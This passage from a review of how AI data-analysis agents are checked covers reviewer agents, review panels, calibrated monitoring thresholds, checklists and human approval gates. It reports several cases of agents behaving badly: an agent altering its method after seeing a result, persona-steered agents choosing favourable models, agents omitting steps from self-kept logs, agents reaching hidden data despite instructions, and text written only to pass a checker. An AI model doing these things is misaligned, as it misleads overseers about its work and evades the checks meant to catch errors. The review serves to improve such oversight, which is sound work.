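The closest recent evidence on whether agents calculate valid p-values comes from P-Bench, by Miao and colleagues. GPT-5.4 reached the right decision with a p-value close to the reference in 65% of easy tasks and 31% of hard ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 54% and 26%. Some of the mismatches may come from defensible alternative tests, and a p-value that is too large reduces power instead of causing a false positive. Still, these rates are too low for a team to assume that an agent's p-values are valid.

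Small errors compound when e-values are multiplied. Miao and colleagues' definition of "close" would accept a reported p-value of 0.014 when the reference value is 0.05. The e-value would then be 4.2 instead of 2.2. If the agent made the same error in three tests in a row, the product would be almost seven times too large, enough to validate a hypothesis when the correct product is 1.5. As with a rule for choosing tests, a team should measure the whole system's false-positive rate on cases with no effect before relying on it with a new model.

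## Do reviewer agents catch methodological errors?

A reviewer agent can look for errors that fixed rules miss, such as a filter that doesn't match the user's question. Its value depends on the share of wrong analyses it catches and the share of sound ones it flags.

Suppose 30 of a team's 100 analyses are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It then flags 35 analyses, 14 of which are sound, and passes 65, 9 of which are wrong. About 14% of the analyses that pass are therefore wrong, compared with 30% before the review.

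Now the team adds a second reviewer with the same two rates, and accepts only the analyses that both reviewers pass.

| Reviewers | Wrong analyses that pass | Sound analyses flagged | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 14 | 14% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 2.7 | 25.2 | 6% |
| Two, with identical mistakes | 9 | 14 | 14% |
| Two, with identical misses but independent false alarms | 9 | 25.2 | 17% |

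If the mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches 70% of the nine errors the first one missed. If they are identical, it adds nothing. The last row is worse than one reviewer, because the second catches no new errors but removes 11 more sound analyses from the pool. Real reviewers probably fall between these cases, since some errors are hard for any model to detect.

### A review panel for particle physics

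*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes JFC, a system with a review panel modelled on the internal review of a large physics collaboration. Given a short request, such as to measure a property of the Higgs boson in archived data, an agent plans and runs the analysis in phases. Each phase has to pass a review, though the early phases use only some of the reviewers.

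| Agent | Role |
|---|---|
| Physics reviewer | Judges the physics as an outside referee would |
| Critical reviewer | Checks the work against the methodology and the field's conventions, and compares it with published analyses and earlier phases |
| Constructive reviewer | Suggests further checks, alternative methods and clearer presentation |
| Plot validator | Runs programmed checks, for example for negative event counts |
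| Citation validator | Checks that the references exist |
| Rendering reviewer | Inspects the final PDF |
| Arbiter | Combines the findings into one verdict |

JFC gives its physics reviewer only the original request and the document under review. It withholds the methodology, conventions, checklists and all earlier feedback so that the system's own criteria don't guide the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer with the same instructions as the analyst could easily confirm that the analysis followed them and miss a mistake in the instructions. NORA similarly hides the producing agent's reasoning from its reviewers. But all of JFC's language-model agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, since superseded, so they may still miss the same errors.

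Reviewers grade each problem as blocking, important or minor. The arbiter then chooses one of three verdicts:

1. It passes the work if there are no blocking problems and no unresolved important ones.
2. It sends the work back for revision if the agent can fix the blocking problems within the current phase. The agent must deal with all of them before it can continue.
3. It escalates the problem if the solution requires a person's judgement or changes to an earlier phase.

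The critical reviewer looks for problems that began in an earlier phase, and a separate investigator agent can trace them to their source. The arbiter can't downgrade the plot validator's most serious warnings. A person also has to approve the analysis before the agent uses the full data.

Moreno and colleagues did not measure the panel's effect. They didn't run the same analyses without it, and they leave experiments with different reviewers and numbers of rounds to future work. Their evidence consists of individual cases. In one, a draft claimed that the data ruled out several standard simulations "at high significance". The panel traced this to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties, a silent statistical error that a reviewer should catch, and the agent withdrew the claim.

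Other problems remained after the review. Moreno and colleagues could compare nine results with published values. Eight were within two standard deviations, but the width of the Z boson was 3.4 standard deviations too low. In its report, the agent attributed the gap to an imperfect correction, which it had not fixed. Moreno and colleagues consider diagnosing a problem without fixing it to be the most characteristic feature of the agent's work.

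The Higgs analysis raises a different concern, because the agent changed its method after seeing the result. Its first fit to the full data gave a signal strength of 0.34, where standard theory predicts 1. The agent then replaced an assumed range for one background with a measurement it had already made but not used, and the result became 1.20. The change was an improvement, and neither figure conflicts with the theory, since the uncertainty was above 1.1 both times. But an agent that searches harder for mistakes when a result looks wrong will tend to move towards the expected answer, even if every correction is sound.

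### Reviewers that spoil right answers

A reviewer that can replace an answer may also replace a correct one. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared the answers models gave alone with the answers they gave after reading another model's. On 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right alone. Both then reviewed the answers of Haiku-5-5, which had got 786 right.

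| Reviewer | Right on its own | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

With Haiku-4-5 as the reviewer, the team would have got fewer right answers than with no review. The two models scored the same when working alone, so those scores didn't predict this. A team should therefore test a model as a reviewer before using it as one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing another answer, because the models also had different instructions in the two roles.

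Bui and Mai's second study is closer to data analysis. They generated 896 small tables of actual and forecast values, each with a question about one statistic and four possible answers. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, chose an answer. The same model then acted as three reviewers: one was prompted to redo the calculation, one to check the definition of the statistic, and one to work row by row. Each reviewer answered once on its own and once after seeing the first answer. For one table, the correct average error was 4 and the first answer was 5. The calculation reviewer changed it to 4, the definition reviewer kept 5, and the row-by-row reviewer changed it to 1.

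On the 512 tables in the final test, the first answer was right 154 times. The calculation and definition reviewers each raised this to 168, and the row-by-row reviewer raised it to 175. One of the two that reached 168 corrected 79 wrong answers but changed 65 right ones to wrong, while the other corrected 49 and made 35 wrong. Choosing a reviewer by its accuracy when answering alone worked as well here as choosing by its accuracy after reading the first answer. However, guessing would get 128 right, so the model could barely do the task, whether answering first or reviewing.

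The reviewer with 79 repairs fixed 22% of the wrong answers and made 42% of the right ones wrong. It improved overall accuracy only because most of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, it could make a stronger model less accurate. If the first model had been right on 70 of 100 tables, for example, only about 47 answers would have been right after review.

Bui and Mai also give an example of shared errors. A local model had written 48 reports on the accuracy of electricity-demand forecasts in Singapore. Bui and Mai compared the figure quoted in each report with the latest output of the model's own calculation. The two figures agreed in 43 reports, but only eight of those were right. In the other five, both figures were wrong. A check that flagged only disagreements would therefore have caught five errors and missed 35. Both figures usually came from the same faulty calculation,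 so their agreement was little evidence that either was right.

### Checking the experiment behind a claim

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured what each kind of check contributes. The system reviews research papers, not raw analyses. It extracts each claim and checks it against the literature, derivations, code and experimental design, sometimes running the code. The design check covers whether each conclusion has a matching experiment, whether the comparisons are fair, and whether the paper includes ablations of the key components. The system then labels the claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

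The test used 300 papers whose claims people had already judged. False support is the share of flawed or questionable claims that the system labelled as supported, and coverage is the share of well-supported claims that it labelled as supported. FactReview and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both ran on GPT-5.5.

| Version | False support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% |
| Without the experimental-design check | 12.7% | 80.2% |
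| With a language model assigning the final label | 12.4% | 80.9% |
| Full FactReview with a more lenient standard | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Codex with the same instructions | 15.3% | 81.7% |

Removing the design check nearly doubled false support. The fourth row suggests that this check did more than make claims harder to approve, as any check might. In that row, FactReview kept every check but applied a more lenient standard, and it approved more sound claims and fewer bad ones than the version without the design check.

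How the final label was assigned also mattered. In the normal system, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program assigns the label by applying fixed rules to those judgements. When Yue and colleagues had a language model assign the label instead, using the same evidence and rules, false support rose almost as much as it did without the design check. A team can therefore benefit from leaving the final decision to a program, even if a language model does the reviewing. JFC's arbiter is a language model, although it can't overrule the most serious warnings.

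Running a paper's code can reveal errors that don't show in a written summary. One paper claimed that its system generated city scenes from a text description. FactReview ran the code with the descriptions "university campus" and "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the program had passed the same description to the part that draws the scene both times. A language model that assessed the paper in a single call had labelled the claim as supported, while FactReview and Codex both questioned it. But running the code gave a valid test of at least one claim for only eight of the 28 papers with code that Yue and colleagues studied.

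With FactReview's reports, graduate students found an average of 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes on their own. Annotators made the list of claims used for scoring by correcting FactReview's own extraction, so the list may favour the system somewhat.

Researchers could measure a reviewer more directly by planting known statistical errors in otherwise sound analyses, because they would know what it should find. They would also need unaltered analyses to count false alarms. FactReview's coverage doesn't provide that count, because a sound claim without the "supported" label may be unverified rather than wrongly criticised.

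### Setting the false alarm rate

Many reviewers give a score instead of a verdict, such as the estimated chance that an analysis will succeed. The team then has to choose a score below which to stop the run. Stopping whenever the score falls below 10% doesn't keep the false alarm rate at 10%. The scores may be badly calibrated, and a reviewer that scores every step has many chances to raise a false alarm, just as an agent that keeps checking a p-value has many chances to get a false positive.

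*E-valuator* turns the scores into a decision with a controlled false alarm rate, which here means the share of successful runs that it flags. It works as follows:

1. The team collects past runs with known outcomes, along with the reviewer's score after each step.
2. On some of these runs, it trains a simple model to estimate the chance of failure from the scores so far. It converts this estimate into a ratio, which measures how much more likely those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one.
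3. It takes the successful runs among the rest and records the highest ratio that each one reached.
4. It sets a threshold that few of these highest ratios exceed. It then flags a new run as soon as its ratio passes the threshold.

For example, suppose 30% of runs fail, and the scores so far imply a 75% chance of failure. The odds of failure have risen from 0.43 to 3, so the ratio is 7. If the ratio were exact, it would be an e-value, and a threshold of 10 would keep false alarms below 10% without step 3. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the method takes its threshold from real runs. It uses each run's highest ratio so that the limit on false alarms covers the whole run and not just one step.

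The method needs enough successful runs to set the threshold. With the settings in the experiments, step 3 requires at least 49 successful runs for a 10% limit and 116 for a 5% limit. With fewer, the method never flags anything.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several sources, the researchers allowed up to 40% false alarms. The raw scores flagged 84% of failed runs and 60% of successful ones, while *E-valuator* flagged 78% and 31%. Applying the calibrated threshold to the raw scores, without the ratio, flagged only 36% of failed runs and 12% of successful ones. The ratio therefore made the scores much more useful, but a 40% limit would be too high for many teams.

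The tests covered maths and question answering, not data analysis, and used older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. For data analysis, the hardest part would be finding out which past runs were right. If a team counted runs with silent errors as successes, the high ratios of those runs could raise the threshold and let similar errors through. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, so the team would need to recalibrate after changing the agent or the reviewer. By default, the method limits only false alarms. A team that worries more about missed errors can reverse the method to limit those instead, but then it can't control how many sound runs are flagged.

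### Opposite conclusions from analyses that pass

A reviewer that judged every analysis correctly could still approve a misleading result if the analysis agent had tried many sound analyses and reported the one it preferred. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* with four questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told each agent to analyse the data rigorously and gave it a persona, which was a short paragraph stating a belief about the question. No persona told the agent to reach a particular result.

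The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each one fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using the earlier results to decide what to try next, and reported one of the 100 models. For each of four questions, 20 agents worked under each of two opposing personas, producing 160 reports in all. A separate agent repaired some statistical errors before the review.

On the immigration question, the two personas estimated how much welfare support changes with each percentage-point rise in the share of immigrants, and their average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. The gap in statistical significance was much larger among the agents, at 5.7 standard errors versus 0.6 among the human teams. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, the personas still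 differed by 0.8 points. Agents with opposing personas also reached different conclusions on the other three questions.

These gaps come only from reports that passed review. The AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, read a summary of each analysis and judged whether any methodological error made the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with PhD-level statistical training answered the same question for 40 of the reports, and at least two of them found no major error in 31 (78%).

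The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Miao, Pritchard and Zou call this moderate agreement, using a measure designed for cases where most items pass. But two reviewers passing reports at random at the same rates, 86% for the AI and 78% for the human majority, would also agree about 70% of the time. If the AI reviewer failed about six of the 40, in line with its overall rate, it failed only one or two of the nine that the human majority failed. It may have been little better than chance at finding the errors that people found. The human reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and on average they each failed 31% of the reports, so the majority vote is an uncertain standard. Neither the AI nor the human reviewers could have found a coding mistake that didn't show in the summary.

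Still, flawed analyses alone probably don't explain the opposite conclusions, because many of the choices that led to them are defensible. An analyst can measure immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving in a period. Models using the number living there mostly gave negative effects, while models using arrivals tended to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents were more likely to use arrivals. When simple models gave negative estimates, one anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and adjusted for those differences, and a reviewer could accept either decision.

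The personas' results were almost identical in the first round, diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further with the choice of a final model. A reviewer who receives only that model can judge whether it is reasonable, but can't tell whether the other 99 models supported the opposite conclusion. Adding reviewers wouldn't help, since they would all lack the same information.

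Miao, Pritchard and Zou propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. For comparison, they collected 4,392 models of the immigration data that had passed the AI review, including some from agents with no stated belief. Building this set cost about $100. To calculate the m-value, they take the share of these models with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then double the smaller share. The middle 95% of the models had z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) between −5.3 and 2.9. A reported z-statistic of 3.2 would have a p-value of about 0.001, which looks like strong evidence, but its m-value would be below 0.05 because it lies outside that range.

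Of the results that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same set. The excess was greatest among significant results, and Miao, Pritchard and Zou consider it consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, so some of the excess may reflect different methods.

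A small m-value also doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. If most agents treated repeated readings from the same patients as independent, the few that handled them correctly could look extreme. The AI review is supposed to remove faulty models from the comparison set, but models with errors the reviewer tends to miss stay in the set, and other results are judged against them.

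## Can reporting checklists become automated checks?

A reviewer agent that reads only a summary of an analysis can't judge anything the summary leaves out. Journals try to prevent such omissions with reporting checklists of facts that a research paper has to state. A program could apply such a checklist to every analysis an agent produces. The program's value would depend on whether it checks the agent's written report or the analysis the agent actually ran.

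### REFORMS and TRIPOD+AI

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist for research that uses a predictive model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It has 32 items in eight modules, from the study's goals to the limits of its findings. Its 19 authors, who work in computer science, data science, mathematics, social science and biomedicine, drew on three earlier checklists and settled the items by discussion among themselves.

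*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers medical models that estimate whether a patient has a condition or will develop one. Its checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems. The team started with 65 candidate items and surveyed researchers, clinicians, editors, regulators and patients in two rounds, with 170 and then 200 respondents. Participants in a consensus meeting then voted on 17 items that were new, reworded or still in dispute.

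| Topic | REFORMS | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Justify that preparation and modelling used only training rows, explain how the split handled duplicates and related rows, and justify each predictor | No separate item, but the glossary rules out any overlap in participants between training and evaluation data |
| Sample size | Report the number of cases and the frequency of each outcome | Explain how the study arrived at its size and justify that it was large enough |
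| Missing data | Report the percentage missing, separately for each outcome class, and any treatment of the gaps | Describe the handling of missing data and give reasons for omitting any |
| Evaluation | Describe the split or folds, justify the performance measure and any statistical tests, check the tests' assumptions, and report uncertainty | Describe how the study divided its data, give a rationale for each performance measure, and report confidence intervals |

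Many TRIPOD+AI items begin with "describe", so an honest description of a bad method satisfies them. An agent that filled in missing values using the whole table, including the test rows, could meet the missing-data item by reporting that it did so. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers to PROBAST for judging a model's risk of bias. The leakage items in REFORMS are stricter, because the same agent would have to justify a false claim that no leakage occurred.

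A program that enforced REFORMS literally could also do harm. One item requires a check of each statistical test's assumptions, but an analyst who always uses Welch's test has no equal-variance check to report and is better off without one. Kapoor and colleagues advise authors and referees to decide which items are relevant to a study rather than require strict adherence to every item.

### What a program needs for each item

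A program can verify some checklist items from the code and data. For others, it can only check whether the report includes the relevant statement, and the rest require someone who knows the subject.

| Item | Checklist | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation used only training rows | REFORMS | Code |
| Number of cases and outcome frequencies | REFORMS | Code |
| Percentage of missing data in each class | REFORMS | Code |
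| Confidence intervals for performance | TRIPOD+AI | Text |
| Reasons for omitting data | TRIPOD+AI | Text |
| Justification of the sample size | TRIPOD+AI | Text |
| Evaluation data represent the population of interest | REFORMS | Subject knowledge |
| Each predictor is legitimate | REFORMS | Subject knowledge |

Some checklist items can be only partly automated. A program can find a sentence that justifies the sample size, but judging the reason takes knowledge of the field. Data can also sometimes help answer a question about the subject. Kapoor and colleagues describe a model for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, that used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis, so the prescription revealed the diagnosis the model was supposed to predict. If the records include times, a program could test whether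 each prescription came before the moment of prediction, but someone would still have to define that moment.

The first item in the table could become the following machine check.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The IDs of the test rows, a runtime log of the rows that each preparatory step learned from, and a fingerprint of the table before and after each step |
| Pass | The log is complete, and no step learned from a test row |
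| Fail | At least one step learned from a test row |
| Unknown | No logged step broke the rule, but the log has a gap |

Suppose a table has 1,000 patients, 200 of them in the test set. If the log shows that the scaler was fitted on only the other 800, it passes the check. If the imputer was fitted on all 1,000, it fails. If the agent filled in missing ages with the column's mean using its own code, the log may not record that step. The fingerprint would still change between two logged steps, so the result would be "unknown". The result would also be "unknown" if nobody knows how the input file was made, because its missing values may already have been filled in, as they were in data reused by two of the civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined.

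The check should report "unknown" as a separate outcome, because counting it as a pass would reward an agent for working outside the log, and counting it as a failure would block harmless steps such as converting pounds to kilograms. A static leakage checker could fill some gaps in the log, but only when it finds a leak. Yang and colleagues' checker missed about a third of leaks, so if it finds none, the answer should stay "unknown".

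### Language models as raters

Language models are the obvious tool for checking items that concern the text, and several studies have compared them with human raters on medical checklists. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) used CONSORT, the checklist for reports of randomized trials. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.28 with the expert consensus, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were unreliable at detecting omissions and methodological flaws, which is the main job of a checklist rater.

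Percent agreement can hide this weakness. Suppose experts judge that a paper reports 80 of 100 items, and a model answers "reported" every time. The model agrees with the experts on 80% of the items but finds none of the 20 omissions. Its kappa is 0, but its score on another common measure, Gwet's AC1, is 0.76, because AC1 uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when most answers are the same.

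That matters for *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), which reports AC1. The study covered 17 rheumatology papers and the 22 items of STROBE, a checklist for observational studies. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, the papers' authors and a panel of five human reviewers rated the papers. The models agreed completely with the human reviewers on standard formatting items, but less on complex methodological ones. ChatGPT-5.2 generally agreed more with the human reviewers than Gemini did on specific methodological items. The researchers suspect that the models relied on surface-level information.

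*Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* reports a headline figure of 85.0% agreement (AC1 0.83) among all the reviewers. If the authors count as one rater, there are eight raters and 28 possible pairs, 15 of which include only people. The figure is therefore a weak measure of how well the models matched the human panel. On some methodological items, agreement between some pairs was worse than chance (AC1 below zero).

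Language models also tend to give higher scores than people do. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of research on keeping medical guidelines up to date, describes a comparison in which models scored guidelines about 25% higher than people did on RIGHT, a reporting checklist. On AGREE II, a tool for judging guideline quality, models also gave higher scores in both of the studies that compared them with people, and sometimes credited a guideline with details it didn't contain. In one of those studies, a model cut the time per guideline from an hour and a half to under three minutes, so using a model for a first pass is still tempting.

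Agreement between models can't replace a human standard. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 20 trials on 37 CONSORT points. Their main measure was the difference between the models' average scores, which would be small even if all three models overrated compliance by the same amount.

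### statcheck in peer review

An automated check is more dependable when the answer follows from numbers in the text. Statcheck, a free program in R, recomputes p-values from the results that a paper reports. It reads the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), in which a t-test looks like "t(30) = 1.96, p = .059". The 30 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, uses this example to explain the procedure:

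1. Statcheck converts the paper to plain text and extracts the type of test, the test statistic, the degrees of freedom and the p-value.
2. It calculates which p-values are possible. A statistic reported as 1.96 could lie anywhere between 1.955 and 1.965 before rounding, which gives a p-value between 0.0587 and 0.0600.
3. It compares the reported p-value with that range. Here, 0.059 is consistent.

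If the paper had reported p = .049, statcheck would have flagged a gross inconsistency, meaning that the recomputed p-value changes whether the result is significant. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues found at least one gross inconsistency in one in eight psychology papers (*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, 2016).

Some journals then made statcheck part of peer review, and the publisher PsychOpen adopted it too. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two adopting journals, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not adopted it. The comparison covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change. Both ordinary inconsistencies and those that affected significance fell considerably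 more steeply at the adopting journals.

Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support. The journals were not randomly assigned to use statcheck, and there were only two in each group. Editors who cared enough about errors to adopt the tool may also have tightened other rules, which could explain some of the decline. The study also measured the kind of error statcheck looks for, and an author can remove an inconsistency by correcting a typo without changing the analysis.

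On the results it can read, statcheck flags inconsistencies with 96.2% to 99.9% accuracy, according to *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*. But it misses results in tables or in other formats. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that statcheck extracted only 648 of 1,120 results (58%) in one validation set.

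Statcheck also misjudges p-values that an analyst has corrected for multiple testing. Suppose an agent runs ten tests, and one gives t(30) = 2.75 with p = .01. If the agent applies a Bonferroni correction, it multiplies the p-value by ten and reports .10. Statcheck recomputes .01 and flags a gross inconsistency, but it would have passed the result if the agent had skipped the correction and reported .01. This seldom mattered in the psychology papers, since Nuijten and colleagues found the word "Bonferroni" in only 0.3% of them. It would matter for agents that correct routinely, unless they reported both values and the check used the uncorrected one.

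In a bachelor's thesis, Pleunes used a language model to find results in articles and a script to check them. On articles whose HTML version contained all the results, this approach detected 98.4% of them, with an accuracy of 97% to 99%. It worked poorly for the GRIM test, which checks whether an average is possible. For example, 20 whole-number answers can average 3.45 or 3.50, but not 3.47. The model often failed to connect the average with the sample size elsewhere in the paper, or to recognise whether the answers were whole numbers. So a language model may collect the inputs for a check well when they are in one sentence but poorly when they are scattered across a report.

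### A good report of a bad analysis

The main objection to automating checklists is that an agent can report every item properly and still do the analysis badly. For example, if an agent computed t(30) = 1.96 from the wrong column and reported it with a matching p-value, Statcheck would not flag an error.

An agent can also write text to satisfy the checker. Suppose the program returns a report because it doesn't justify the sample size. The agent can add that the study had about 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation if it had 64 people per group, or nine-tenths of a standard deviation if it had 20. It can truthfully write such a sentence about a study of any size, so it can always pass a check that looks only for the sentence. A useful justification includes the smallest effect that matters, which the team should record before the agent opens the data.

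People also fill in checklists loosely. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* cites Blanco and colleagues, who examined 12 randomized trials to see whether authors' submitted checklists matched their articles. Only one article fully adhered to CONSORT. An overall score can hide which items are missing. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* divides the number of items reported by the number that apply, so every item counts equally. A paper that omitted only the justification of its sample size and the handling of missing data could score 25 out of 27, or 93%.

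Checklists can nevertheless change what authors provide. Kapoor and colleagues report that in 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data. After the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, more than 75% did, although sharing remained optional. The checklist may not account for the whole increase, because there was no comparison group and sharing was already becoming more common. Shared code lets others look for errors that the text doesn't reveal.

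Collins and colleagues recommend that authors give the page or line where each checklist item appears. An agent could instead be required to cite the line of code and the runtime log entry that support each answer, which a program would then check. If the agent reports that scaling used only training rows, the program looks up which rows the scaler was fitted on. If it reports that 4% of ages are missing, the program recounts them. The program could also fill in many of the report's numbers itself, so that the agent never types them.

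The runtime has to write the log, as RADAR does with its observations, because agents that keep their own records leave things out. The log should also cover every run, not just the last, or the program can't check the REFORMS item on how the authors selected their final model.

Another REFORMS item requires a script that reproduces every result, so the program can check the reported numbers by running it. Reproducing results is hard when people do the research. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the 12 papers in a special issue and succeeded with seven. Part of the trouble was missing software versions, which a runtime can save automatically. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code, such as a missing filter on trial accounts.

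None of these studies tested whether checklists tied to execution records reduce silent errors in agents' analyses. Such records should be most useful for catching false statements about what the agent did and for checking rules that a program can apply to the log, such as keeping test rows out of data preparation. They help much less with items that need subject knowledge. For example, a log that lists the patients in the test set can't show whether they resemble the patients a hospital will treat next year. For that item, the check should return "unknown" until someone who knows the hospital answers it.

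## Where should a person have to approve the analysis?

Some questions need a person's answer, but a person who must approve every step may soon stop reading carefully. A team therefore has to choose which decisions need approval and when to ask. The main reason to ask early is that once everyone knows the result, it can influence the choice of a new method if the first one needs correcting. Computing time is seldom a reason, because an agent can redo most analyses in minutes or hours.

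| Decision | Possible error | Cost of finding it after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Question and outcome | The agent compares total revenue instead of revenue per customer | Redo nearly everything, knowing which outcome gave the better result |
| Exclusions | The agent drops patients who stopped taking the drug | Rerun from the cleaning step, knowing which rule favours the drug |
| Split | One patient's scans are in both the training and test data | Discard every score, and reuse rows that have already shaped the model |
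| Model and test | The agent treats repeated readings as independent | Rerun the test, with a temptation to keep whichever p-value is smaller |
| Opening held-out data | The agent is still choosing between models | Collect new data |

Only the opening of held-out data is impossible to undo with more work on the same dataset.

### Before, during or after

A team can require a person to approve a written plan before the agent gets the data. Researchers already do this through preregistration, filing a dated plan before they know the results. With Registered Reports, a journal also reviews the plan at that stage. Because the agent hasn't produced an estimate yet, the estimate can't sway the person approving the plan. However, no plan anticipates every problem, such as a clinic that recorded weights in two units.

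A plan also has to settle exclusions, control variables and the statistical model, as well as the question. Miao, Pritchard and Zou found that their agents reached divergent conclusions from the same data. The researchers repeated the experiment after fixing the exact quantity that every agent had to estimate, and agents with opposing personas still differed by similar amounts.

Approval at each stage lets a person stop an error before later steps build on it, but it is risky because the person sees the estimate change along the way. In a particle-physics project by Badea and colleagues, which Moreno and colleagues contrast with their own, a physicist gave the agent detailed feedback after every attempt. Such feedback can correct real mistakes, but a supervisor might stop looking for them once the answer seems right.

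A final review interrupts the work least, but to be useful it needs a log of the agent's decisions, including the alternatives the agent rejected. Here is an invented log entry from a trial of a blood-pressure drug, with 200 patients on the drug and 200 on a placebo. The estimates give the drug's effect in millimetres of mercury, with 95% confidence intervals, and negative numbers favour the drug.

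| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Exclude patients who took less than 80% of their doses |
| Reason | They did not follow the treatment |
| Time of decision | After the first estimate |
| Patients removed | 61 on the drug, 27 on the placebo |
| Estimate under this rule | −4.1 (−7.0 to −1.2) |
| Alternative: exclude those below 50% of doses | −2.9 (−5.5 to −0.3) |
| Alternative: keep everyone | −2.3 (−4.8 to 0.2) |

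A summary might say only that the agent excluded 88 patients who didn't follow the treatment, which sounds routine. The log entry gives a reviewer several reasons to object. The rule removed more than twice as many patients from the drug group as from the comparison group, perhaps because side effects made them stop. The agent also chose the rule after seeing an estimate, and the result isn't significant if everyone stays in. The main analysis of a randomized trial usually keeps everyone, because dropping patients for what they did after random assignment can make the groups differ.

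The runtime should record the time and the counts, and hide the estimates from anyone still choosing the exclusion rule. Before choosing, the approver needs only the reason, the alternatives and the number of patients each would remove.

### Blinding in particle physics

Particle physicists follow an established rule called blinding, which keeps the result hidden until they have fixed the method. JFC, the system by Moreno and colleagues, applies it to agents. At the start, an agent defines the signal region, the part of the data where the particle or effect should appear, and the agents may not look there. The work then goes through three stages:

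1. The agents develop the analysis on an artificial dataset that matches what theory predicts. They also add a fake signal of known size and check that the method recovers it.
2. After the reviewer agents pass this work, the agents run the analysis on a random 10% of the data in the signal region. The reviewers check it again, and the system stops.
3. If a person approves, the agents run the analysis on all the data.

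The approver receives a summary of the draft report, the reviewers' verdict with any unresolved minor problems, the main results from the 10% sample, and links to all the files. The approver also gets a checklist of seven conditions, such as whether the method recovered the fake signals and whether the 10% sample showed anything unexpected. The person can approve, request changes or halt the analysis. The decision goes into a log that agents can add to but not edit, which also records the approaches that failed and why.

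Moreno and colleagues argue that software can carry out and review an analysis, but that a person should decide when to reveal the result. This is the only approval the system always requires. Nobody has to approve the initial strategy, since a poor one would waste only part of a run that takes about ten hours, whereas people can't unsee a result. Moreno and colleagues also want experts to validate the finished analysis before anyone treats it as a scientific result.

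The gate has weaknesses. The ban on looking at the signal region is an instruction to the agents, and in Sargsyan's adversarial test, instructions alone failed to keep any program away from hidden data. A checklist can also contain a false pass. In the Higgs analysis, the agent made an error when it programmed the test of how well the model fitted the data, so every fit looked nearly perfect until the agent replaced the test.

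The gate also comes before the full result, so it doesn't cover changes made afterwards, such as the Higgs agent's change to its background estimate. The stated protocol includes no further human approval for such a change. A team could add this approval and also require the report to give the results from before and after the change.

### How well do people check an agent's analysis?

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) gave 22 employees of a software company answers from Code Interpreter, an early data-analysis tool from OpenAI. The participants could read the code and a plain-language explanation, and search and filter the data tables. They made 52 checks, 39 of them on wrong answers.

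In 41 of the 52 checks, the participants began with the AI's procedure, and they often turned to the data only after something looked odd. In at least five of the 39 checks on wrong answers, the researchers did not record the participant noticing a problem. This probably understates how often people miss errors in ordinary work, because the participants had just seen an AI mistake in a tutorial.

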